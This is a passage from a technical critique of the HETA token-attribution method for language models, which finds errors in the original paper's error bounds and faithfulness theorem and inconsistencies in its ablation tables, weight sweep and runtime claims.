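The guarantee for the low-rank version of HETA, which approximates the Hessian with 64 directions, has a related problem. It uses the appendix's definition and bounds the error in $S_i$ by $\sqrt{d}$ times the size of the discarded part of the Hessian, where $d$ is the length of an embedding. But token $i$'s rows contain $d \times Td$ entries in a prompt of $T$ tokens, so the correct factor is $d\sqrt{T}$. For $d = 4{,}096$ and $T = 512$, the correct factor is about 1,400 times as large as the stated one.

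### The faithfulness theorem

Theorem A2.2 is the paper's main argument that HETA predicts masking effects better than gradients or KL divergence alone. It concerns the absolute difference between the measured drop from masking a set of tokens $R$ and the sum of their scores. In simplified notation, with $D$ now the change from masking $R$, the theorem is

$$\text{error} \le \min\{A, B\} - \beta c_1 \sum_{i \in R} \|D_i\|\,\|H_{ii}\| - \gamma c_3 \sum_{i \in R} \Delta_i^+ + C\|D\|^3.$$

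$A = \tfrac12\|H\|\,\|D\|^2$ is an upper bound on the error of a gradient-only estimate, and $B$ is a similar bound for KL divergence. $\Delta_i^+$ is the mask-one effect of token $i$, or zero if that effect is negative. The constants $c_1$ and $c_3$ are positive.

This upper bound on an absolute error becomes negative when the masking step is small enough, so it can't hold there. $A$ shrinks with the square of the step, while the two subtracted sums shrink only in proportion to the step and eventually exceed $A$. Pramanik and colleagues say that HETA is strictly better than the alternatives for sufficiently small steps, but this is the range where the bound is impossible.

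In the two-token example, the bound is negative even for a full masking step. The example meets all three of the theorem's assumptions: the function is smooth, each KL divergence differs from the mask-one effect by a known amount (0.83), and the curvature scores match the zero curvature. With both tokens masked, $A$ and the curvature term are zero, and the mask-one effects sum to 2. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the theorem's upper bound on the error is therefore $-c_3$, but the actual error is 1.9.

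The proof starts from the error bounds for the other two methods and subtracts HETA's scores from them. Raising a score reduces the error only while the scores sum to less than the total change in log-likelihood. HETA also does not add its scores to a gradient-based estimate, so its scores need not be as accurate as that estimate. In the example, the gradient alone predicts the drop of 2 nats exactly.

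Pramanik and colleagues correctly prove that the error of a gradient-only estimate is $\tfrac12|D^\top H D|$, with the Hessian $H$ taken at some point between the masked and full prompts. They also claim a minimum error whenever every eigenvalue of the Hessian (its curvature along each principal direction) is far from zero, but this requires the eigenvalues to have the same sign. For $\tfrac12(x_1^2 - x_2^2)$, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) doesn't change the function's value, and the gradient at (0, 0) correctly predicts no change, so the error is 0, although the claimed minimum is 1.

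A separate theorem presents HETA as the solution to a least-squares problem, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ minimize the squared subset error over random masks. The theorem's conclusion that this gives the best possible combination of the two terms under the gate is true by definition, and the best combination may still have a large error. Fitting the weights would at least put the scores on the right scale. In the two-token example, $\gamma = 12$ makes the scores correct for every subset.

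The main experiments don't fit the weights. Weights fitted on one set of prompts could also fail on another, because the three rows of the earlier table need very different values of $\gamma$. Fitting them separately for each prompt would require many masked runs, which an analyst could instead use to fit a free score for every token.

### Evidence on ranking

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four language models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 3B, GPT-J 6B, Phi-3 Medium and Llama 3.1 70B. They used three existing datasets. In LongRA, distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". TellMeWhy contains questions about why characters in short stories act as they do, and WikiBio contains biographies for the models to continue.

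HETA had the highest Soft-NC and Soft-NS in every test against nine other methods. Its Soft-NC scores were 2 to 7 times those of the next-best method. But as Zhang and colleagues note, token attribution has no standard evaluation protocol, so it matters whether other metrics give similar results. Pramanik and colleagues also ran conventional deletion and insertion tests for GPT-J on LongRA. The following table compares the results for the same model and dataset, where higher is better throughout. GiLOT is another attribution method, which they included only in the conventional tests.

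| Method | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | Deletion (AOPC) | Insertion (AOPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| GiLOT | – | – | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| HETA | 10.3 | 2.31 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

HETA is first on all four metrics, but its lead on the conventional ones is small. Its 0.01 lead over GiLOT on deletion is within the reported variation between runs. Integrated gradients has the second-highest Soft-NC in the table but the lowest deletion score. HETA's very large lead on Soft-NC therefore probably reflects something specific to that metric more than a fivefold improvement in ranking tokens.

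The best evidence for the ranking comes from an intervention test on 2,000 examples. Pramanik and colleagues replaced the contributions of individual tokens inside the model with those from a reference run and measured the drop in the target's log-likelihood. In GPT-J, HETA's ranking correlated at 0.78 with these drops, compared with 0.62 for a ranking based on causal tracing (another intervention method), 0.53 for HETA without its gate and 0.41 for gradients. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were similar. Replacing HETA's top five tokens lowered the log-likelihood by 0.143 nats on average in GPT-J, compared with 0.067 for the gradient ranking's top five.

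This test produced both the scores and the measured drops in nats, so Pramanik and colleagues could have compared the sums of the two. They reported only the rank correlation and the average drops.

The paper also introduces a dataset of 2,000 paragraphs, each joining part of a story to a science passage that answers a question. Its metric, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), is the share of the total score on the relevant science tokens minus the share on the story. GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose the relevant tokens, and two human experts checked 200 examples. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, higher than ReAGent's 3.35 to 3.78. But HETA's scores are never negative and sum to one after normalization, so by this definition its DSA can't exceed 1. The published figures must use some other scale, which the paper doesn't explain.

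### Removing components

The next table shows Pramanik and colleagues' results after removing parts of the method. The Soft-NC and Soft-NS results are for GPT-J. The last column gives the rank correlation between the scores for a sentence and for its active or passive rephrasing, from a separate test that uses Phi-3 by default.

| Version | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | Rank correlation after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
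| Full HETA | 9.78 | 2.31 | 0.91 |
| Gate only | 3.12 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 | 1.45 | 0.54 |
| KL divergence only | 2.23 | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| Curvature and KL, no gate | 4.31 | 1.84 | 0.68 |
| Curvature and KL, equal gates | 3.89 | 1.76 | 0.61 |

The full method does much better than any of its parts, which supports combining them. However, the last two rows should have the same rank correlation, because giving every token an equal gate multiplies all the scores in a prompt by the same constant, which can't change their order. They differ by 0.07, which is more than the reported variation between runs, so the two versions must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

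This table has no version with the gate and KL divergence but without curvature, so we can't use it to isolate what the Hessian adds. A later test on all four models includes that version. Removing curvature lowered the F1 score for finding the tokens that support an answer from 0.81 to 0.72, while removing the KL term lowered it to 0.69 and removing the gate lowered it to 0.64. The Hessian therefore seems to help, but less than the other two components.

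It isn't clear that the experiments computed the scores exactly as described. The KL term requires a masked run for every context token, or about half a million runs for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens. For a model the size of GPT-J, this would take about 5,000 seconds at the peak half-precision speed of the A100 graphics processor that Pramanik and colleagues used, even if each run reused all the computation before the masked token. They report 455 seconds for the full method, for prompts of both 512 and 1,024 tokens.

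### The weight sweep and its "faithfulness" column

Only one experiment might measure additivity. Pramanik and colleagues varied $\beta$ and $\gamma$ while keeping their sum at 1, and reported "faithfulness", a quantity for which lower is better.

| $\beta$ (curvature) | $\gamma$ (KL) | "Faithfulness" | F1 against labelled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.179 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.143 | 0.84 |
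| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.124 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.254 | 0.68 |

Equal weights gave the best result in both columns, which is a reason to prefer them for ranking. The paper doesn't define the faithfulness column or give its units, but its theory uses the term "faithfulness error" for the absolute difference between a measured drop and the sum of the scores, so the column may be an average of that error. If so, the column's meaning depends on which tokens were masked.

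If the analysts masked the whole context, the column would give the average size of the gap in equation 6, and 0.108 nats would be strong evidence for the claim. But this is hard to reconcile with the first row, which uses KL divergence alone. There, the gates make the scores sum to no more than the largest single KL divergence in the prompt, so an average error of 0.179 nats would mean that the whole context typically adds at most 0.179 nats to that largest divergence.

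If Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution masked one token at a time, a low average error would be easy to achieve, because most tokens in a long prompt hardly affect the target. Suppose 10 of 500 tokens each change the target's log-likelihood by 1 nat when masked alone, and the rest have no effect. Giving every token a score of zero would produce an average error of only 0.02 nats.

The other metrics can't show whether equation 6 holds, because multiplying all of HETA's scores by 100 would multiply the left side of the equation by 100 but leave every ranking and normalized score unchanged. The sweep doesn't test the scale of the scores either, because it keeps $\beta + \gamma$ fixed. Measuring the difference between the two sides directly would take one extra forward pass per prompt, with the whole context masked, since HETA already runs the model on the full prompt.
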